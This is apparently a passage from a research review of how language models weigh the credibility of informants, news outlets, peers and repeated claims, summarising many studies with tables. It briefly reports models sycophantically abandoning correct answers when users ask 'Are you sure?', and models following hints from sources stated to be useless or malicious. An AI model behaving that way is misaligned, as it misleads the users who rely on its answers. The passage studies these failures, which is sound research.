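Answering as themselves, all six models ranked the speakers the other way round, rating the spiritual leader more credible by 0.5 to 4.6 points. Guan also had each model answer as 301 of the original participants, based on descriptions of their country and religious views. Four models still favored the spiritual leader, and DeepSeek and Qwen rated the two about equally. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the spiritual leader's rating fell in every case, and the scientist now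 rated higher in most comparisons.

This resembles the way preschoolers take questions about toys to one person and broken toys to another. But the children's tasks had right answers, while the physics statements were as meaningless as the originals, so the models were matching the speaker to the vocabulary. That may help with real claims about physics, but it doesn't help models reject nonsense in the right jargon. There were only two statements of each type, so the results may also depend on their wording.

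In the other study, people had rated their confidence in one of their own scientific or religious beliefs. They then imagined asking a trusted expert who shared the belief how it worked, and hearing "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery". Guan asked models the same questions and had them answer as if they were those people.

| Change in confidence (seven-point scale) | People | Range across six models |
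|---|---|---|
| Religious belief, "unknown" | −0.61 | −0.63 to −0.12 |
| Religious belief, "mystery" | −0.61 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
| Scientific belief, "unknown" | −1.00 | −1.24 to −0.61 |
| Scientific belief, "mystery" | −1.13 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

When an expert reported a mystery, people lost some confidence in their religious beliefs and the models lost almost none. The nearest finding on children is that three- and four-year-olds prefer a knowledgeable speaker to one who admits ignorance. However, the ignorant speaker did not know the names of everyday things, while the expert may be reporting something that nobody knows.

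A model answering as a religious person is also predicting what somebody else would say, which isn't the same as weighing testimony for itself. When the models answered as themselves, they initially gave religious beliefs only 2 to 3.4 points, so those scores had little room to fall.

Models' ratings can also fail to predict their behavior. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* compared how much models said they trusted another model with how much they invested with it and how easily it persuaded them. Reported trust was either weakly or strongly negatively correlated with these measures. Guan partly avoided this problem by asking mostly about the claims instead of the speakers, but did not test whether the ratings predict what a model would recommend in conversation.

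### When a model can judge the answer itself

In Harrow, the models had little besides the record to go on, because the cracked bell they were asked about was imaginary. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, studied models that could also judge an answer by its content. They gave two small models, each with about three billion weights, a math or coding problem along with answers from two peer models. The prompt included five earlier problems, on which one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. The same peer was right about the new problem, so a model could have answered every problem correctly by copying it.

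Zhou and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. Then they reversed the peers' roles on the last problem, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have failed badly.

| Accuracy of the trained Qwen model on math | Peers gave answers only | Peers gave reasoning too |
|---|---|---|
| Usual peer right | 73% | 87% |
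| Roles reversed | 62% | 81% |
| Both peers wrong | 5% | 49% |

The model mostly ignored the record but relied heavily on the peers' current answers. It had probably learned that one of the two answers was right and that it should pick the more plausible one. This strategy was sensible because one of the two answers was right in every training problem.

Epistemic Context Learning is a method for making models use their peers' track records. The model first writes a profile of each peer from the history alone, then sees the new problem with the profiles but without the history. Even before any training, this separation raised Qwen's accuracy on coding from 50% to 76%. The model could already work out who was reliable but had not used that knowledge, rather like the three-year-olds who could say which woman had been better but did not favor her answers.

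Zhou and colleagues then added a reward for naming the reliable peer. With answers only, Qwen's accuracy rose to 81% on math and 89% on coding, and with reasoning it reached 100% on both. The math percentages correspond to a test of only 37 problems, so the rise from 73% to 81% is three more right answers. Without this separation, when the model saw everything at once, the same reward lowered its math accuracy from 73% to 62%, because it learned to guess which peer was reliable from the current answers.

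Larger models could follow the two steps without extra training. On 40 difficult science questions, with one honest peer and three that argued for wrong answers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% when it had the peers' history and 90% when it didn't. With the history, GPT-5.2 improved from 92.5% to 97.5%. But a model that relies on a track record will also accept wrong answers from an informant with a good one. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% when the peers' roles were reversed.

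Zhou and colleagues supplied the whole history at once, while a child has to build one up. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) comes closer to the child's task because its memory updates estimates of six advisers' reliability as verified results come in. These estimates fell as the advisers became less accurate, but they did not match how often each adviser was right.

### Deciding whether to rely on a partner

A listener who knows how reliable someone is still has to decide what to do about it. It may be worth checking even a good partner's work when a mistake would be serious, but there is no point checking anyone's work, even a bad partner's, if the result couldn't change the decision. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested models on such decisions in 324 scenarios. In each, a model decided three times in a row whether to rely on a fallible partner, check its work, help it or take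 over. The prompt explained how the partner behaved and what everything cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at each point.

| Model | Best choice made | All three choices best | Invested in learning about a partner (of 15 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 |
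| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 |

Models could respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. In one scenario, the cheapest policy was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure, so they took the partner's record into account but were too cautious in both cases.

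Models also bought too many checks. In 32 scenarios where the best first move was not to check, Sonnet paid for a check 29 times and Gemini 26 times. In more than half of these scenarios, even a free check could not have reduced later costs.

Yet some of the same models missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, two advisers suggest different routes. Reserving both routes is slightly cheaper at first (an expected cost of 1.84 instead of 1.86), but it reveals only whether at least one of them worked. Relying on a single adviser shows whether that adviser is any good, which lowers the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. The last column of the table counts how often each model accepted a small initial cost for such information. Sonnet did so in 1 of 15 cases, although it readily paid for information labelled as an audit.

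Poor estimates of reliability explained only some of the models' mistakes. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities a perfect reasoner would have reached. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, and Luna corrected four of its six but made three new ones.

The closest parallel is the experiment in which children who had seen more false statements gathered more evidence about a new claim. Those children had to work out that checking was worthwhile, and the experiment assigned no cost to it. The models were given the partner's behavior and the costs in the prompt, and most still misjudged whether to check.

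### Speakers with something to gain

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, examined informants who might want to mislead. In a two-player guessing game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw a number that was either the other player's advice or that player's answer, observed secretly. Like people, the models moved their guesses further towards the secretly observed answer, which the other player had no reason to distort, than towards advice. They also moved further when the players were cooperating than when they were competing.

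A second experiment varied motives more finely. Someone recommends an investment, a property or a medical treatment, and the prompt gives the speaker's relationship to the listener and what the speaker earns from the recommendation. Wu and colleagues compared the models with a mathematical account in which a speaker tries to maximize

λ × (listener's benefit) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's benefit)

λ ranges from 0 for a perfectly selfish speaker to 1 for a perfectly altruistic one. A rational listener treats a recommendation as weak evidence that a product is good if a selfish speaker would have made it whatever the product's quality. Wu and colleagues asked each model to rate the speakers' trustworthiness and incentives, calculated how much weight each recommendation should carry given those ratings, and compared that weight with the model's opinion of the product.

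For four large models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between the two was between 0.79 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. For three smaller models, it was between 0.29 and 0.61. Models trained to reason at length did worse than the large ordinary ones. The correlation was about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. R1 did reasonably well when it was the listener, but when it was advising a user, its judgments had no sensible relation to the speakers' motives.

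The correlations were much weaker in realistic text. Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the product names, and asked three of the large models about each channel's motives and the product's quality. Correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. Models also did better on short transcripts than long ones, possibly because long ones contain more irrelevant detail.

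The drop probably overstates how much worse the models became. Every YouTube channel had a sponsor, whereas the invented speakers might earn nothing or a large sum, so motives varied less among the channels and would explain less of the variation in anyone's opinions. The transcripts also contain other evidence about the product, which the mathematical account leaves out. A high correlation shows only that a model's ratings are consistent with each other, not that its judgment of the speaker is correct. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

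Children who are told that one person is honest and another dishonest use this to decide whom to believe. The invented recommendations resemble that task because the prompt states the motive. The advertisements are closer to the experiment with the stranger at the kindergarten, where nobody said what the stranger wanted.

### Small models and base models

All the models in these experiments had received further training after pretraining and before testing, except perhaps the small ones that Zhou and colleagues trained. Two other studies help show how a model's size and training affect how much its trust depends on the source.

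*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested small reasoning models with two or three billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions. Each prompt ended with a hint, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)". A professor's hint influenced the models more than a dog's, but a dog's influenced them about as much as a friend's. For two models, Qwen and Gemma, a dog's hint multiplied the odds on the suggested answer by at least seven on average.

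Guo and colleagues then gave Qwen and Gemma a source with a stated accuracy r. On a question with four options, the source names the right answer with probability r and any particular wrong one with probability (1 − r)/3. Its hint should therefore multiply the odds on the suggested answer by

3r / (1 − r)

The multiplier equals 1 when r is 25%, so a hint from a source with that accuracy should have no effect. A hint from a less accurate source should make the suggested answer less likely. As accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the multiplier should grow by a factor of 361, but it grew by a factor of about 4 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt stated that the source was never right. They also moved slightly towards answers suggested by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

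Qwen and Gemma moved away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, but not when a source that was always mistaken said it was right. This resembles the sticker game, where three-year-olds learned to go against an arrow but not against a speaker. The children, though, had to resist spoken advice in person, while the models only had to combine two sentences.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. They rewarded a very small model for following hints from both an informative source and a useless one. The model came to follow the useless source too, though less than the informative one.

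Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared base models with the versions that developers later tuned in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of models with seven or eight billion weights and measured how far a suggestion moved the odds towards a wrong answer. Some of this effect is unrelated to trust, because merely mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it.

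In base models, a professor's statement nearly tripled the odds compared with a bare mention. A claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" had about the same effect as a bare mention. Tuning made the models discount this stranger slightly, and in three of the model families it gave the professor's word much more weight. It also made models much more likely to drop a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure?"

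Pretraining therefore seems to give models some tendency to trust experts, but this is weak evidence that base models can use a track record. The professor and the stranger differ in status as well as accuracy, and a model might respond to the word "professor" alone. The stranger's record is also a single phrase, not a list of past claims to evaluate. In *Taken out of context* (2023), a base version of GPT-3 learned which of two invented news sources was more reliable, but from fine-tuning data, not from a prompt.

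Guan proposes giving the same questions to base and tuned versions of one model. The base version might also treat spiritual claims as a separate category, because people write about science and religion so differently. If only the tuned version did this, the more likely cause would be training that teaches assistants to treat religious belief with respect.

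## Models weighing named publications and institutions

When a prompt names a publisher but gives no track record, a model can judge the publisher only by the reputation it learned in training. Names can strongly affect which source a model chooses. But when a single source contradicts a model's answer, the source's reliability makes almost no difference to how much the model changes that answer.

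### Asking, telling and asking again

The evidence about single sources comes mainly from Learn2Discern, a test that Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. After it answers, they tell it that a named news site "said the answer is" a certain number and ask the question again.

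The 4,248 questions include trivia, common-sense facts and search engine queries. Others come from World Bank statistics and a long-running survey of American opinion, because models are less likely to have memorized those answers. The sources are 132 news sites, 22 for each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels. The reliability scores combine the ratings of several organizations, which broadly agree.

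The researchers produced the site's claim by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They paired claims with sites regardless of the sites' reliability, so a reliable site was wrong as often as an unreliable one. This let them separate the effect of the source from that of the claim's accuracy. They ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models.

Call the model's first answer P₁, its second answer P₂, the truth T and the site's claim C. Two quantities describe each trial:

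update = |P₁ − P₂|

improvement = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

Improvement is positive if the claim is closer to the truth than the model's first answer was. Ashkinaze and colleagues then calculate three scores:

- Source discernment is the rank correlation between the update and the site's reliability. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities always rise together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.)
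- *Truth discernment* is the rank correlation between the update and the improvement.
- *Correct defense* is the share of trials in which the model keeps its answer, out of those where it was right and the claim was wrong.

Suppose a model is asked how many countries there are in Africa and answers 50, when the correct answer is 54. A site with a reliability of 0.9 gives 27, and the model changes its answer to 40. The update is 10, and the improvement is |50 − 54| − |27 − 54| = 4 − 27 = −23. In another trial, a site with a reliability of 0.4 gives 54, and the model accepts it. The update and the improvement are both 4. The model changed its answer more for the more reliable site, which raises its source discernment. But that site's claim was less accurate, so the larger change also lowers the model's truth discernment. Neither trial counts towards correct defense, because the model's first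 answer was wrong.

The example also shows a problem with the truth score. A model that starts close to the truth can make a large update only by moving towards a bad claim. If a model's first answers were all correct and it then went a tenth of the way towards every claim, its truth discernment would be −1, the worst possible. A score of zero, which Ashkinaze and colleagues describe as chance, therefore requires some resistance to bad claims.

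### Better on truth, no better on sources

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

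Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for all 13 models. This score alone would be weak evidence, because it compares updates across questions whose answers differ enormously in size. A model may revise its answer by a few units when asked how many legs a spider has, and by millions when asked for a country's population. Those differences could easily hide the effect of the source.

A second measure avoids this problem by comparing pairs of trials with the same question and the same kind of error. It is the share of pairs in which the model moved its answer further for the more reliable site, with ties counting as half. Every model scored 51% or 52%, where 50% is chance. Ties pull the score towards 50%, and models left their answers unchanged in about half of all trials. But even if 80% of the pairs were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the model moved further for the more reliable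 site in only 60% of the rest.

Updates correlated more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. Both correlations are tiny, though, so it would be misleading to say models simply trust famous sites.

Larger and newer models generally did better on truth discernment and correct defense, with Qwen an exception. They were not consistently better at judging sources. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than its smaller version, but GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that general reasoning ability helps a model spot a bad claim, while judging a source requires knowledge of that site. Another possible reason is that better-informed models keep more of their answers, which leaves fewer trials in which the source could make a difference.

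A user's report of what a website said is hearsay, and a model might reasonably discount all hearsay equally. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that they had searched the web themselves and verified what the site said, or showed them the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed close to zero.

GPT-5, the newest model in the study, dates from 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026, so we can't infer from these results how current models would score. But scores on truth improved steadily without a matching improvement on sources, so there is little reason to expect that progress in general ability has fixed the problem.

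Models also used outside claims best on the question sets where their own first answers were most accurate. They were much less accurate about countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. So a model may handle search results worst on the subjects where it most needs them.

### When a poor source should change a model's answer

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 299 American chatbot users whether models should behave as the three scores require. Average agreement on a nine-point scale was 8.1 for source discernment, 7.9 for truth discernment and 7.6 for correct defense. But the survey's examples for truth discernment and correct defense included the true answer. A model that has just been contradicted isn't told which answer is true, so it needs a rule that depends only on information available to it.

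Suppose a listener gives her own answer a probability q of being right, and considers n other answers equally likely. A source with reliability r gives one of those other answers. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the odds that the source's answer is right rather than hers are

((1 − q)/n × r) / (q × (1 − r)/n) = r(1 − q) / (q(1 − r))

This is greater than 1 exactly when r is greater than q. The listener should therefore switch if the source is more likely than she is to be right about this kind of question. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) recommends a similar comparison between a model's confidence in its current answer and the credibility of the new evidence. Of three small models discussed there, SmolLM3-3B behaved as if every suggestion were fully credible, GPT-4o Mini resisted even correct ones, and Qwen3-4B came closer to following the rule.

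By this standard, a poor source should often change a model's answer. If a model assigns its guess a 30% chance of being right and the source is right 40% of the time, the odds favor the source by about 1.6 to 1. If the model is 95% confident, neither this source nor a much better one should change its answer.

A claim's accuracy gives the model a reason to accept it only if the model can detect that accuracy. It may be able to, because recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. A model that cannot recall Haiti's ratio of pupils to teachers in 1984 may still know that 400 is absurd and 45 is plausible. In that case, the alternatives are not equally likely, and a plausible claim deserves more weight than the formula above gives it. An accurate claim from a poor source can then persuade the model mainly through its content, with the source serving as little more than a reminder.

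The rule also implies that a perfect score for correct defense is desirable only if a model is always certain of its correct answers. A model that is 60% confident in an answer should defer to a source that is right 90% of the time, even when the model's answer happens to be correct.

A sensible model could score quite low on source discernment. If its confidence in its own answer is 20%, it should adopt the figure from a source that is right 50% of the time, just as it would from one that is right 90% of the time. It should be more confident in the second case, but Learn2Discern records only the figure the model gives. The two sources lead to different answers only if the model's confidence in its own answer is between 50% and 90%. Experimenters could avoid this limitation by measuring confidence too. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) did so for evidence in general, and found that helpful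 evidence raised confidence in the right answer in every model tested.

Good and bad news sites may also differ less on these questions than their ratings suggest, because the ratings describe a site's journalism as a whole, and a disreputable site can copy a World Bank figure correctly. Still, the questions ranged from facts the models knew to facts they could only guess, so a site's reputation should have been able to change the answer in many cases. A model that used reputations even moderately well would probably have scored higher than 52%.

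### Rating a source and using the rating

A model could ignore a site's reliability because it misjudges the site, or because it judges the site well but doesn't use that judgment. Ashkinaze and colleagues separated these problems by prompting models to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change their answers a lot for highly reliable sites and very little for unreliable ones.

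The models' ratings of the sites had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside scores, so the ratings were informative but contained many errors. The models' updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.089 with the outside scores. The 0.089 was still higher than the result with the plain prompt, which shows that models can make more use of their information about a source when instructed to. Similarly, the models in Zhou's experiments did better after writing a profile of each peer.

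The figure of 0.46 may exaggerate how much the models relied on the source. If each site had one fixed rating, and its true reliability affected the model only through that rating, we would expect a correlation with the outside scores of roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. The actual correlation was half that. The models had seen the claim before they rated the site, so an absurd number in the claim could have lowered both the rating and the update. Rating a site lower for an absurd claim is reasonable, but the 0.46 would then partly reflect the models' response to the claim.

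The researchers tried three other prompts:

- Asking models to think step by step improved two of the truth-related scores.
- Asking them first whether their original answer was correct made them better at keeping correct answers.
- Describing the task as a Bayesian update, with more weight for reliable sources, raised source discernment. But it also made models change their answers too much, so they gave up more correct ones and their truth discernment fell.

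None of these prompts is clearly best for every purpose, because a prompt that makes a model more responsive to good sources can also make it too responsive in general.

Famous outlets are easier for models to rate. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, put the same news articles under different mastheads, showed them to models that can read images, and asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. One model with seven billion weights favored "yes" by more than 500 to 1 for the *New York Times* and "no" by nearly 100 to 1 for the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. Its ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with a professional rating service's, although with so few outlets the true figure could be much lower. Larger models' rankings generally agreed better with outside opinion.

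The newspaper's name influenced the models' judgments more than whether the article cited good evidence. Liao and Cao regard this as a possible failure, but they had asked about the news source, and one badly sourced article is weak evidence about a whole newspaper. Their result shows that models have learned the reputations of news sources, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model would believe the article.

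Obscure outlets are harder for models to judge. *MEDIAREF* (2026) found that when models wrote background checks on news outlets, the checks on local papers often contained little useful information. Few people write about local papers, even trustworthy ones. Many of Learn2Discern's 132 sites were also relatively unpopular, which may help explain why the ratings there were so much less accurate than those of the eight famous outlets.

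Rating sources does not necessarily improve answers. In a small experiment, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model assess how trustworthy its documents were before it answered questions about common misconceptions. The model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Choosing between named sources

Before researchers began testing named sources, they had noticed a gap between how models rate evidence and how they use it. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one paragraph from the web arguing for each answer. They measured a paragraph's persuasiveness by how often the model gave the answer it supported. When they asked models to rate each paragraph from 1 to 5, the ratings had little relation to this measure.

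The winning paragraphs tended to be those that most resembled the question. Adding an opening sentence that stated the text was about that question made a paragraph considerably more persuasive. Adding scientific references or rewriting it in a neutral tone made no difference or made it less persuasive. Wan and colleagues concluded that models neglect signs of credibility that people care about. But ignoring these references may not be a serious mistake, because another model had just inserted them and they added nothing to the truth of the claim. The models were from 2023, and even then the strongest, GPT-4, did not tend to favor paragraphs that resembled the question.

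Wan and colleagues did not show models where the paragraphs came from. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, each attributed to a different outlet, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and online shops. The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed with one another, while the smallest had weak ones. These preferences often differed from those the models stated when asked about the outlets directly, so a developer cannot find out how a model will treat sources just by asking it.

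The models' preferences depended on the subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about health, but 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. They chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, in 97% of comparisons involving electronics and 51% of those involving groceries. Preschoolers also match experts to subjects, but the children in those experiments had just watched the experts at work, while the models were given only names.

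Models were less sensible about how a source was presented. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it was given the service's name, but in only 53% when it was given the service's account name on X. Some models treated an outlet differently when given its founding year instead of the equivalent age. A model that relies on how a name looks could be fooled by an impostor with a similar name.

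Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-wing, centrist and right-wing coverage of the same story. Most of the larger models preferred left-wing and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices changed noticeably, and right-wing articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-wing or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favor any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

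Khan and colleagues take no position on whether these preferences are good. Choosing the more reputable outlet is reasonable if two stories are equivalent and the question is about journalistic standards. It is harder to defend choosing a worse article because of its outlet's name, or relying on the name after being told not to. The models tested were fairly small, even at the time.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, run their own searches for products, hotels and research papers. Another model, which could not see the sources, judged how many of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then looked at pairs of results in which one met one requirement fewer than the other and the searching model picked only one of the two.

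| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Worse result chosen (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of the name, because results from preferred sites might also be better in ways the judge missed. But Song and colleagues also swapped the sources' names while keeping the content the same. All 12 models chose the same item more often under a preferred name, by 2.5 to 65 percentage points depending on the model and the kind of search.

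Models seem to rely on names partly to fill in missing facts. When a shop's price was not shown, they sometimes justified choosing it by saying that it was usually cheap. The preference weakened in all five models tested when the researchers added the same price to both products. Telling the models that the shop had no bearing on the price hardly weakened the preference, but telling them that the other shop was usually cheap did. As in Khan's experiment, it was hard to make a model disregard a reputation, but here the researchers could counter one reputation with another.

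Song and colleagues also showed how training can produce such preferences. They trained three models to choose the better of two products from invented shops, with one shop having the better product in 80% of the training examples. The models then chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where the products were equally good. When the shop had the better product in only half of the training examples, the models showed no preference.

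The researchers call this a shortcut, but it is also close to what selective trust requires. The models learned from feedback which shop tended to be better and stored this in their weights. That knowledge would be useful when a product's description was incomplete, but it becomes a fault when it outweighs what the description says.

These strong preferences contrast with Learn2Discern, where names had almost no effect. The difference could be similar to one in the experiments on young children, who prefer the more accurate of two speakers but tend to believe a speaker when there is only one. The models in the shopping and news experiments could compare sources side by side and had not yet given an answer, whereas those in Learn2Discern saw one source after they had already answered. The subject matter also differed, and many of the news sites were less familiar than Amazon or the BBC. Researchers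 could tell these explanations apart by giving models Learn2Discern's questions with two sites that disagree.

### A test in Turkish grammar

People often show how much they trust a source without being asked to rate it or choose between claims. Turkish speakers can do this through their choice of past-tense verb ending. Traditionally, *-DI* suggests that the speaker saw the event or is sure of it, while *-mIş* suggests that the speaker inferred it or heard about it. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, used these endings to compare people with language models.

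Seventy-five native speakers completed sentences that attributed news either to a trusted source, as in "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ...", or to a less trusted one, such as the lady next door. The news was secondhand in both cases, so only the trustworthiness of the source differed. People used *-DI* in 48.5% of completions after trusted sources and 36.5% after less trusted ones. Among completions that used either ending, the shares were 68% and 52%.

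Karakaş and Şimşek then gave 200 such sentences to ten models. They asked the models to fill the gap freely, fill it with a past-tense verb, or choose between two verbs that differed only in their endings. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model used *-DI* after a trusted source, excluding answers with neither ending.

| Model | Free completion | Past tense requested | Choice of two |
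|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned for Turkish | 6.9 | 2.2 | 16.0 |
| Orbita | −14.0 | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.7 | −3.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, tuned for Turkish astrology | −20.4 | −9.7 | 10.9 |

Only Gemma 3 showed a fairly steady difference of about the size seen in people. In Orbita and the astrology model, the direction of the difference depended on how the researchers asked. Many free completions used neither ending, and the researchers counted three attempts at each sentence separately, so the statistical tests for that format make the evidence look stronger than it is.

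When the models had to choose between two verbs, no single model's difference was statistically reliable after correction for the number of models tested. But eight of the nine models that gave usable answers leaned the same way as people, and the ninth never chose *-DI* at all. This suggests that many of the models were slightly sensitive to the source, although they were all given the same sentences and could have been responding to some accidental feature of them. Several models also used one ending almost regardless of context, so the source could have little effect on their choices. None of the models with a stated size had more than 32 billion weights, so larger ones might follow the human pattern more closely.

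## Models facing majorities and repeated claims

A claim that appears in many search results may have only one source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 19% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches they examined were wire stories, syndicated pieces, or articles shared by papers with the same owner. A model that counts every copy as independent evidence will put too much trust in the most reprinted claims.

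To study how models respond to majorities and repeated claims, researchers need claims the models know nothing about, from sources with no reputation. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used invented claims and invented sources.

### Fictional facts from fictional sources

Each of their prompts contains two tables about a made-up person, building, product or other thing. The tables are identical except for one detail, such as whether a woman's eyes are blue or green. There are 7,440 such pairs, and the two versions in each pair are equally plausible.

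Each table can carry the name of an invented source, which may be a government agency (such as the civil registry of a fictional place), a newspaper called the *Herald*, a private person, or a social media user with a random name like @GrantedMortal7505. The model must answer A or B to say which detail is right.

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 instruction-tuned models that anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion weights. They recorded the probability each model gave to each letter, and defined its preference for the source of table A as

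source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

If a model gives "blue" a 50% probability without sources, and 60% when an agency supports blue and a social media user supports green, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because models tend to favor one position.

All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information without one. Overall, they ranked government first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and the same number kept the overall order when they could also answer "Can't be answered". All the models favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

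This is selective trust, but none of the sources had a track record, so the experiment can't show whether the models favor reliable sources. The models have learned which kinds of source people usually treat as authoritative. Preschoolers have similar starting assumptions when they trust an unfamiliar adult over an unfamiliar child.

### Why Learn2Discern gives a different picture

This clear ranking seems to conflict with Learn2Discern, where Ashkinaze and colleagues found that a news site's reliability barely affected how far models changed their answers. But the two tests require models to do different things.

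A model can distinguish a civil registry from the social media account @GrantedMortal7505 by name alone, but to distinguish a good news site from a bad one, it needs to have learned that site's reputation. The models in Learn2Discern had also already answered from their own knowledge. A model has no knowledge that could settle a fictional woman's eye color, so even a slight preference for one source can determine its answer.

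The measurements also differ. Schuster's method detects small changes in probability, while Learn2Discern records only the number a model gives. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest of the 13 models, preferred government to social media by 3.4 points. A preference that small can appear reliably over thousands of prompts but rarely change an answer. The two experiments agree on popularity, since the updates in Learn2Discern followed a site's popularity slightly more than its reliability.

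These differences probably don't explain everything. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models two conflicting reports about invented events, side by side. The prompt stated that one source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. They then swapped the two records and measured how much more often the model chose a claim when its source had the better record.

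| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

Qwen had no prior knowledge of the events, could compare the sources directly, and could almost always identify the better one, but it did not use this when choosing. As in Learn2Discern, prompting can close some of the gap between identifying the better source and relying on it. In the slightly older Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of swapping records from 1 point to 26. Organizing those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.

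### Two users, or one user twice

Schuster and colleagues next gave models conflicting claims from a government agency and from social media users who agreed with each other. They presented the users' agreement in three ways and measured how much each one shifted a model's preference, compared with when only one user contradicted the agency.

| Evidence against the agency's single table | Average shift (percentage points) |
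|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table with both users named above it | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

All 13 models sided with two users over the agency when the users had separate tables, but the models stayed with the agency when the same two users shared one.

Siding with two users can be reasonable, because two independent informants can outweigh a single better one. But a second copy of a table from the same user had nearly the full effect, and attributing that copy to somebody else added only about 4 points. If the models had been responding to independent agreement, the same user's second copy should have had no effect. It also shouldn't have mattered whether the two users shared a table, because the prompt names the same two supporters either way. Most models even preferred an anonymous table shown twice to a table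 shown once with a named source.

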